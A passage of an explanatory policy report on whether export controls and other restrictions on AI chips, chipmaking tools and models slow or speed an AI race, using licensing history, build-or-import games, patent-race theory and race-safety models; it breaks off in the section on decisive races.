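# Does restricting access to advanced AI slow or speed up a race? What export controls do, and what they tell rivals and allies

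## What is restricted, and what would count as slowing a race?

An access restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule or company decision that denies some buyers or users what they need to build or run AI systems: chipmaking tools, chips, computing services, trained models, or the use of a model. An export control is an access restriction in which a government requires a licence before an item can go to certain foreign parties. The United States has used export controls against China since October 2022, at first on chips and the machines that make them. For eighteen days in June 2026, it also applied export controls to two finished AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the American developer Anthropic.

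The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for American lawmakers, describes Washington's two aims for the chip controls as sustaining the American lead in advanced chips and AI, and slowing China's development of competing capabilities. Both aims are relevant to a race, meaning that each competitor speeds up because it values being ahead of the other. But the controls can achieve one aim without the other. A rival can be further behind than before and also growing faster, so people who think the controls worked and people who think they backfired may both have their facts right.

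### Five layers, and what happens after delivery

AI depends on a chain of inputs, and it matters which one a government restricts, because they differ in whether the buyer can copy them, whether the seller can get them back, and whether anyone can switch them off remotely.

The machines that make chips are at the bottom, and five companies lead their supply: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that 89 percent of the industry's added value comes from the United States, Europe and Japan. Copying such a machine is slow because the copier also needs its specialised components. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the United States restricted chips first, then the tools for making chips, then the parts for making tools. Governments can't recall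 machines already in Chinese factories, but they can withdraw people who help to run them. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records that the October 2022 rules restricted "U.S. persons" from supporting certain chip production in China. Such measures constrain production gradually and do not shut it off.

Chips are just as hard to copy without a suitable factory, but they are small and easy to move. The American Action Forum notes that enforcers cannot track them at scale, and smugglers keep delivering them. Sellers can also design around a limit. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a version for China called the H800 with a slower link between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600), and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it for its language model. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to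 have some way of checking whether they have been diverted. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) explains that the options include periodic audits and location checks, and complains that the bill's deadlines are far too long. Audits and location checks can find a missing chip, but they do not stop it from working.

Rented computing is different because the customer never holds the hardware, so the owner of the data centre can end the service. But the customer can keep any model already trained on the rented chips.

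Model weights are the hardest item to control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes them as the billions of numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Once a developer publishes it, as developers of open-weight models do, nobody can recall it or switch it off, so any control on weights must be applied before release.

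A model that runs only on its developer's servers is at the other extreme, because the developer can cut off access at once. Users send requests and get answers but never receive the weights. The developer cannot take back answers it has already given. Anthropic received the June 2026 order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. By Rozenshtein's account, it withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

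These differences determine what a restriction can achieve. Denial means withholding a technology so that the other side has less of it, and it works best on tools and chips that the rival cannot soon make. Leverage is influence gained by supplying something the other side would lose if supply stopped. A supplier of rented computing or a hosted model can threaten to cut off what the customer already uses. A chip supplier can threaten only to stop future deliveries, and a developer that has published a model's weights has no such leverage because it cannot take them back.

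### Licences, letters and "deemed" exports

American law divides export controls among three departments. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses arms, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for AI chips.

A licence is permission for a particular export, so a licence requirement can come close to a ban without being one. BIS attaches a review policy to each requirement. Under a "presumption of denial" the exporter should expect a refusal, and under "case-by-case review" the answer depends on the buyer and the safeguards. In January 2026 BIS moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 from the first policy to the second for Chinese buyers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced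 Computing Commodities*. These exports still need a licence. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need licences for goods others can buy freely, but it can still grant those licences. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports for Huawei and SMIC, two Chinese technology companies that were on the list.

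The law also applies outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American tools or software can need an American licence, even if it never enters the country.

BIS can restrict exports quickly by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter. It uses the letter to notify the company that certain exports now need a licence, including exports of items that no published list covers. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Each letter sets out its own scope and review policy, and a recipient who ignores it breaks the law, as Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024) explains. Such letters often come before a public rule. BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022, shortly before the October rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The order to Anthropic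 was an is-informed letter.

The third term, "deemed export", means that if a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to France. Export restrictions can therefore reach people inside the country. Under the rule, set out in BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons, such as refugees, do not count as foreign. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the June 2026 letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It is much less settled whether typing a question into a model from abroad is an export. Rozenshtein notes that the controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of American online software, and that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to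 remote access.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Congressional Research Service dates most of the steps up to September 2025; law firms, news reports and BIS itself supply the later ones.

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and supercomputer items bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS adds the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the first limits.
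- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and the first control on model weights.
- April 2025: the Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, and Nvidia expects $5.5 billion in charges, as Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported.
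- May 2025: the administration abandons the Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: it approves H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS extends the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies.
- November 2025: BIS suspends that extension in exchange for a Chinese pause on rare-earth controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*; the pause now runs to 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
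- January 2026: BIS opens the way for H200 sales, which President Trump had announced with a 25 percent payment to the government, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) recounts.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's two models on the 12th and lifts the restriction on the 30th, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
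- July 2026: lawmakers move three export control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing objects, as reported by Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that rent significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies, and formally deletes the unused control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
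- December 2026: Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backs the chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description of the controls as a whole, which now cover more layers than in 2022, but less so of the controls on chips. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the same administration restricted the H20, approved its sale in return for a share of the proceeds, and then opened a way to export the more powerful H200.

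### Five things "slowing the race" can mean

People who argue about whether all this has slowed the race are often measuring different things. There are at least five candidates:

1. The rival's capability today: what it can train and run now, compared with what it could have managed without the restriction.
2. The size of the lead: the distance between the two competitors, in capability or in the months the follower needs to catch up.
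3. The rival's rate of growth: how quickly it improves from wherever the restriction left it.
4. The leader's own pace: how quickly the most advanced systems improve.
5. The risk either side accepts: how much testing or caution it gives up in order to move sooner.

The American Action Forum concludes that controls can slow China's progress but not stop it, a claim about the first and third measures. The aims that the Congressional Research Service lists concern the first three measures. The US government did not design the chip controls to slow American companies, so by its own standard the controls can succeed completely while AI as a whole advances as fast as before.

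It could even advance faster. A chip that does not go to Shanghai can go to a data centre in Texas, and the January 2026 rule reflects this competition for supply by requiring exporters to certify that American buyers have enough before they sell to China. Lost revenue has the opposite effect, since a chip company that sells less abroad has less to spend on its next design. On the fifth measure, a larger lead might let the leader test for longer, but it might also push the follower to test less. The size of the lead does not show which effect is stronger.

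The measures can give very different results. Suppose a rival has 100 units of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and its stock grows by 30 percent a year. A control cuts the stock to 50 units but also prompts the rival to build its own supply, which raises growth to 60 percent a year.

| Years after the control | Compute without the control | Compute with the control |
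|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 130 | 80 |
| 2 | 169 | 128 |
| 3 | 220 | 205 |
| 4 | 286 | 328 |
| 5 | 371 | 524 |

The two paths cross when 50 × 1.6ᵗ = 100 × 1.3ᵗ, or (1.6/1.3)ᵗ = 2, which gives t ≈ 3.3 years. Until then the rival has less computing power than it would have had without the control, and afterwards it has more. If we count all the computing done since the control began, rather than the stock on a given day, the rival needs just over five years to make up the loss. The bottom rows of the table don't matter to anyone who expects the decisive AI systems within three years.

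If a leader has 400 units of compute, it has four times as much as the rival without the control and eight times as much with it. But the rival would take 5.3 years to reach 400 units without the control and 4.4 years with it. The second measure alone therefore gives opposite results, because the control doubles the lead in compute but shortens it in time.

All of this assumes that the control causes the faster growth and that the faster growth lasts. If growth falls back to 30 percent after two years, the rival stays about 24 percent below its old path for good. If growth rises only to 40 percent, the rival takes more than nine years to catch up with its old path. If the rival was going to grow at 60 percent anyway, the control only set it back by about eighteen months.

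That last possibility may apply to China, which in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, adopted a national plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls nonetheless spurred on Chinese governments and companies, but concedes that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of localisation.

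The main policy positions rest on different expectations about these numbers. Those who would deny China advanced chips expect the loss to last because they think Chinese industry cannot soon replace what American companies would have sold. Those who would sell want to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and deprive any domestic substitute of the customers it needs to improve. A third camp would restrict only chipmaking tools, reasoning that a country that buys chips has to keep buying them, while one that buys the tools may be able to make its own. The fourth position is to offer continued supply for as long as the other side keeps to agreed limits on what it builds.

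## When does denial lead a rival to build its own supply?

An advanced chip factory takes years to build, so a government that waits for a cutoff before starting one will go without chips in the meantime. It has to decide while it can still import chips, based on whether it expects a cutoff.

In a simple game, a rival expects a cutoff with probability q and can develop a domestic substitute at cost F. The substitute is worth v if the cutoff comes and nothing if it doesn't, because the rival would then keep buying the better foreign product. Building the substitute therefore pays when q × v is greater than F.

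If a domestic substitute is worth v = 40 in a cutoff and costs F = 15 to build, in any unit of money, building is worthwhile once the probability of a cutoff, q, exceeds 15/40, or 0.375. If controls on chipmaking tools then limit domestic factories to poor chips and v falls to 12, building is not worthwhile even when a cutoff is certain, because the substitute is worth less than it costs.

### What changes the rival's calculation

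The relevant q is the chance of a cutoff at any point in the factory's working life. If a rival sees a 10 percent chance of a cutoff each year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, which is enough to justify building when v is 40. (This slightly overstates the case for building, because a cutoff in the fifth year leaves the factory less time to earn back its cost.) So a rival may build even while its imports are booming, and a supplier that has never cut anyone off can prompt it to build just by keeping the option open. The same reasoning applies to allies that buy American chips.

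Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools have opposite effects on a rival's decision to build. A control on chips raises q, to 1 for the products it already covers. A control on tools lowers v, because it makes the domestic chips worse, and probably raises F. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, restrictions on chipmaking equipment are potentially effective, but export controls cannot halt every shipment of chip technology. If a government only wants to discourage building, tool controls work better, and chip controls alone are counterproductive. But cutting off tools makes domestic tools worth developing. The rival then faces the same decision about tools, probably with a higher F, since toolmakers need specialised components.

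Smuggled chips weaken the case for building, because v strictly measures how much better the substitute is than whatever else the rival can get after the cutoff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game-theoretic model of export controls. In their model, very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and lax ones allow circumvention to persist, so the most effective controls lie in between. This finding is hard to apply without a way to measure where "very strict" begins.

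F changes too, partly because of the controls. When imports stop, domestic makers gain customers who would otherwise have bought foreign chips, and filling those orders teaches them to make chips better and more cheaply. Suppose this experience cuts F by 15 percent a year:

| Case | v | F | Building pays once q passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool controls | 40 | 15 | 0.375 |
| Tool controls halve the value of domestic chips | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
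| Tool controls leave domestic chips much worse | 12 | 15 | never |
| No tool controls, after two years of experience | 40 | 10.8 | 0.27 |
| Much worse chips, after two years of experience | 12 | 10.8 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the rival might build its own supply despite the tool controls. It would still have to be almost certain of being cut off, but it is if a chip control is already in force.

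Domestic chipmakers gain fewer customers from a cutoff when other foreign suppliers can still sell. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) modelled a complete break in semiconductor trade between American firms and China, and estimated that the American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Mainland China's industry would gain about $9 billion of sales, South Korea's would gain $21 billion, and those of Europe, Taiwan and Japan would gain between $12 billion and $15 billion each. But that estimate covers semiconductors in general. Few companies outside the United States sell advanced AI chips, so cutting off those chips should leave Chinese makers a larger share of the lost sales. Their share should also be larger if the other supplier countries join the control.

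Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, concludes that sanctions on choke points draw less productive firms into the market, and that these sanctions end up helping foreign firms and harming domestic ones unless existing firms and new entrants cooperate almost completely.

In *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, Miao (2024) estimated some of these effects using data on foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. Foundries behind the leader pay 22 percent of what the leader pays per unit of research, because knowledge spills over to them. A control that stopped the spillover completely would make each step about four and a half times as expensive for them. But Miao also simulated American rules that keep leading foreign foundries from expanding in China, and found that such rules can help lagging Chinese firms catch up by securing the home market for them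 during trade disruptions. The net effect depends on how well the rules block spillovers, the size of the Chinese market and the likelihood of disruption.

The United States faces a version of the same choice. Miao calculates that a 25 percent subsidy for chip factories, the rate in the American CHIPS Act, is the best one for American consumers and taxpayers if the risk of trade disruption is 35 percent. At lower risks the best subsidy is smaller. (The closeness of 35 percent to the 0.375 above is a coincidence.)

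None of this rules out denial. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* models a game in which the United States moves first and China responds, and concludes that American advantages in semiconductors force difficult trade-offs on China. In this report's terms, that conclusion depends on F staying high and v staying low for long enough to matter.

### Selling to keep a rival dependent

If cutting off supply can prompt a rival to build its own, continuing to supply it might prevent that. Gallini (1984) argues in *Deterrence by market sharing* that an established company may license its technology to a potential competitor so that the competitor has less reason to do its own research. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) similarly argues that scarcity will push China to invest more in its own chips, particularly Huawei's, so American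 companies should sell it highly capable chips, though not their best ones.

Selling chips to China to slow its domestic chip industry works only if those chips help China less than the lost domestic growth would have. But a sale adds compute now, and the reduction in domestic supply comes later, if it comes. In the earlier example of a control that halves a rival's compute but doubles its growth rate, selling would leave the rival with more compute for the first 3.3 years and less only after that. Holding back the best chips limits the immediate gain, but weaker chips do less to keep buyers away from Huawei, and any chip good enough to do that is also useful for training models.

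For imports to take customers from Chinese chipmakers, Chinese buyers must also be free to choose the American product. A government that wants a domestic industry can discourage imports, cap them or require data centres to buy some of their chips at home, and Beijing's response to the H200 sales directly tests whether buyers have that freedom. Buyers must also be able to get enough chips, because in a shortage they will buy both imported and domestic ones.

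A rival's decision to build also depends on whether it expects supply to continue. A Chinese planner who watched Washington restrict the H20 and then approve its sale has little reason to put q, the chance of a future cutoff, near zero. Suppose past cutoffs lead the planner to set q at 0.6. With v = 40, the substitute is worth 24 on average, so a rival whose cost of building, F, is 15 builds even while it can buy chips. Chip sales could still prevent this, but only by taking so much business from domestic chipmakers that F rises above 24, and the rival's government can avoid that by buying from them itself. Gallini's firms face less of this problem because a licensing contract binds the seller. Threatening to stop supply as leverage makes the problem worse because each threat raises q.

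Another premise, which CSIS shares, is that revenue from China pays for American research. But as long as demand elsewhere exceeds supply, chipmakers can sell a chip kept out of China to another customer for about the same money.

Brookings also notes that Huawei's large base of phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa gives customers there a reason to buy its AI chips. A Chinese substitute is then worth something even if no cutoff comes, which the simple game leaves out. If it is worth 5 without a cutoff, building is worthwhile when 40q + 5(1 − q) is greater than 15, so the threshold falls from 0.375 to 0.29. This weakens Brookings' own case for selling, because the prospect of exports gives China a reason to build whether or not Nvidia is in its market.

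### When a competitor gives up

In a race, the rival's decision also depends on how far it is behind the leader, which the discussion so far has left out. In the economic theory of patent races, even a competitor that is only slightly behind may quit at once.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), model two firms competing for one patent. Each firm's chance of discovery rises with its experience, and one firm starts slightly earlier. The patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research costs but not both firms'. If both continue, the early starter is the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever the other does. It will not leave after that, so the late starter can only lose money. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter drops out at the beginning, however small the other firm's head start.

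That conclusion holds only if the follower can never get ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues relax this condition in two ways. If research has two stages, a lucky follower may finish the first before the leader. If each firm sees the other's effort only after a delay, a follower can close a small gap before the leader reacts. With the delay, a firm one step behind sometimes tries to catch up, but a firm two steps behind still drops out. Firms spend at the highest rate when they are level near the finish.

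Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, also find that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. When they add uncertainty, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the follower keeps working but the leader works harder, and both increase their efforts as the gap narrows. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, calculated how hard each side works in a three-stage race of this kind, with effort scaled to the value of the prize:

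| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

When the leader in a modeled race is one stage from the finish, the two sides' combined effort is half as large if the follower is one stage behind as it is if they are level, and more than 80 percent smaller if the follower is two stages behind. This is probably the best theoretical support for denial, because it implies that a control could slow both sides. It also counts against selling chips, which might help a rival catch up. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) finds that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. These models cover only effort,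 not any caution that competitors give up for speed.

Other assumptions reverse the result. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, assumes that a firm's past research keeps contributing to its chance of discovery. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can then do less research, and the follower eventually does more than the leader. Doraszelski points to the public Human Genome Project, which sped up sharply in 1999 after a private competitor, Celera Genomics, challenged it. In this model, competition is not necessarily fiercest when the two sides are level. The follower may still do less research than the leader early on if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last.

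Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people in simulated patent races and found that they put in the most effort when tied, less when ahead and the least when behind, as Harris and Vickers would predict. But in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, which tested the Harris and Vickers model directly, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a wide gap did not lead to near-monopoly.

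A follower is therefore most likely to be discouraged when it can see that it is behind, has no shortcut to the front, and would gain little from coming second. A private chip company may be in that position, but a state usually isn't, because a second-best chip still runs its data centres after a cutoff. A state can also keep funding chipmaking at a loss when a firm would have to stop. Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Chip War with China Is Failing* makes this point about Beijing, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) puts China's spending on domestic chipmaking at the equivalent of an American CHIPS Act every year.

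A competitor that starts further from the finish can still win if it values the prize more highly. In one of Vickers's examples, both sides are equally patient and progress rises with the square root of spending. A competitor that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can then start up to twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up, provided the prize is worth that much effort. Greater patience has a similar effect. Vickers also finds that a competitor has an advantage if it mainly wants to stop its rival from winning, which describes some governments better than it describes most firms.

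However, Beijing can fund a long effort to catch up and still end up with worse chips. Miao's data on foundries show that companies rarely leapfrog their competitors, and that those that stop competing to make advanced chips seldom return.

### Withholding a finished model

Replacing a finished AI model is easier than replacing a chip industry. A rival can train its own model, steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, train on the restricted model's answers or wait for another developer to publish something comparable. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks who has to wait longest when a model is withheld.

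The two main groups in Commey's model are sophisticated adversaries, who include states and well-funded criminals, and defenders, the many people and organisations that could use the AI model to protect themselves, such as maintainers of widely used software. If the developer restricts access, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, with a rate of λ per year and an average wait of 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

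Later access counts for less than earlier access, at a discount rate ρ. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ therefore loses 1/(λ + ρ) discounted years of access to the restriction. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, adversaries lose 0.77 years and defenders lose 0.95. The main result is that restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

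This does not mean the developer should release the model. Release also helps opportunistic attackers, who have few substitutes of their own, and nobody can recall published weights. Adversaries may also find substitutes more slowly than defenders do. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, release gives adversaries 3.7 times as much additional capability as defenders at the one-year mark, assuming the model is equally useful to both.

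Restriction is harder to justify when a state already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then leaves that state's capability unchanged and takes a tool away from defenders, so the only justification left is that doing so prevents misuse and lasting harm among everyone else.

Commey also considers giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later. This helps only if the defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy protections at a rate of 2.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders deploy at 0.5 and adversaries find substitutes at 4, it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve those odds.

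Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs to see how much the best policy depends on such numbers. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 18.3 percent of the combinations, and publishing the weights with safeguards in 43.6 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of inputs tested. The share for developer control fell to 7.7 percent with a narrower range and rose to 32.3 percent with a wider one.

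The model assumes that the developer keeps to its announced policy, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that each group's rate is constant and independent of the other's. Independence is hard to defend, because one open-weight release can give both groups a substitute on the same day. Even then, the two groups may not benefit equally. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its open-weight Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the weights but be unable to run them.

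The more serious omission is that, in Commey's model, the restriction itself does not affect how fast adversaries find substitutes. Commey lets groups that value access more try harder, but keeps their rates of finding substitutes the same across the policies being compared, and leaves effort that responds to the severity of the restriction for future work. If withholding a model leads a rival to spend more on its own, as the build-or-import game suggests it can, the delay will be shorter than Commey's formula implies. Chip controls may lengthen the delay by slowing the training of future substitutes, though Commey points out that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

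Actual waiting times for a substitute are largely unknown. Commey cites cybersecurity tests from July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. But these gaps are between release dates, and Commey says nobody has measured how long a particular government needs to get a substitute working.

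## Does a wider lead make the race safer?

In the research races of the previous section, trying harder only cost money. Powerful AI could also cause accidents that harm everyone, and a developer can often finish sooner by testing less. One argument for denying rivals access is that a developer with a wide lead can spend some of its extra time on safety. Some formal models support this argument, but in others a modest lead over a hostile rival is more dangerous than no lead.

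### Lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

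Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. So the follower doesn't challenge the leader as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. A leader that wants to be as safe as possible without inviting a challenge chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

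With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2. It can expect a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from letting the leader win, so it has nothing to gain by making that cut. Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the advantage a team would get from dropping every precaution.

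| Effect of a restriction | Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Doubles the lead and the enmity | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Doubles the enmity only | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

Only the ratio matters, so a restriction makes this race safer only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity. The last row is the case of a control that angers the rival without holding it back, perhaps because smugglers or domestic factories fill the gap. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the inequality uses only the follower's. What counts is how much the restricted side minds losing. (A later section looks at whether export controls have made China more hostile.)

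The inequality gives only an upper limit on the leader's safety level, since the follower would also stay out at lower levels. However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a more general model in which luck can decide the winner and proved that it has a single equilibrium when both sides know each other's capabilities. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, that equilibrium approaches the Δ/e formula.

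### A rival that deploys from behind

In the Armstrong model, a follower can't cause a disaster unless it overtakes the leader. That assumption is optimistic, because a state that is behind can still deploy a system it only half understands and hope that it works.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait until it understands it better. Deploying the most powerful version it can build is riskier than deploying one well within its knowledge. In one example, a lagging state that deploys its best version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it first caught up with the leader, it could deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 percent risk.

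The laggard's decision to wait depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that its inferior version would settle the contest. If that product is small, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and a gap is safer than a tie. If the product is large, the laggard takes the risk of deploying while still behind. It would be more cautious if it were level, so closing the gap lowers the risk. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

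Risk therefore does not fall steadily as the lead grows. A laggard with no real chance gives up, a level competitor can be careful, and a capable laggard in between has the most reason to cut corners. Stafford and colleagues suggest that when a frustrated laggard is about to gamble, outsiders could make the world safer by helping it catch up or helping the leader get further ahead, though they prefer reducing the enmity. The same chip control could therefore make the race safer if the rival is already far behind, but more dangerous if the rival was almost level. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk, so any hostility a control creates counts against it whatever happens to the lead.

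The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can be used to compare a gap with an exact tie but not to estimate how many months of lead are dangerous. It also holds the speed of research constant, whereas a chip control works mainly by changing that speed.

### An experiment with trailing players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this kind of behaviour in people. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe". A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds,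 after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points.

Only players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. So a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

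The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also expected each player's attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis done afterwards, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most robust result is that players imitated unsafe moves. When a player was level and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe in the next round. The evidence that position matters is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so trailing players took more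 risks. This effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) in a regression that accounted for the player's first move, and it was not significant (p = 0.113) in the one that did not. The coefficients point slightly the other way for players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent.

A more basic problem with using this to test the effect of a lead is that players fell behind only by making fewer unsafe choices than their opponents. Trailing players had therefore been more cautious, and their later unsafe moves may have been retaliation as much as fear of losing. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causal. An experiment that randomly gave some players a head start would be much more informative.

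The experiment is even weaker evidence about how states behave. No player restricted another, so it cannot show how someone reacts to being held back deliberately. A failed gamble hurt only the player who took it, while the AI disasters in these models hurt both sides. The participants were individuals playing for small sums over about nine rounds, with a full view of their opponent's moves and progress, whereas governments act through ministries and companies, with years between decisions and a poor view of what the other side is doing. The experiment makes it somewhat more plausible that a person would act like the frustrated laggard, but it doesn't show whether Beijing or Washington would.

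### Decisive races and misjudged leads

Emery-Xu and colleagues use "decisiveness" to mean how far a small lead settles the outcome of a race. In their model, a side's chance of winning depends on the gap in performance and on a number, m, that sets how much the gap counts. A state with a performance advantage of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6, and 98 percent when m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since each side has a strong reason to give up safety when the smallest advantage settles the outcome. If luck decides most races, cutting corners gains little, so both sides stay careful.

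Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results in open journals. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a weapon. It then spent heavily and went ahead with its first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

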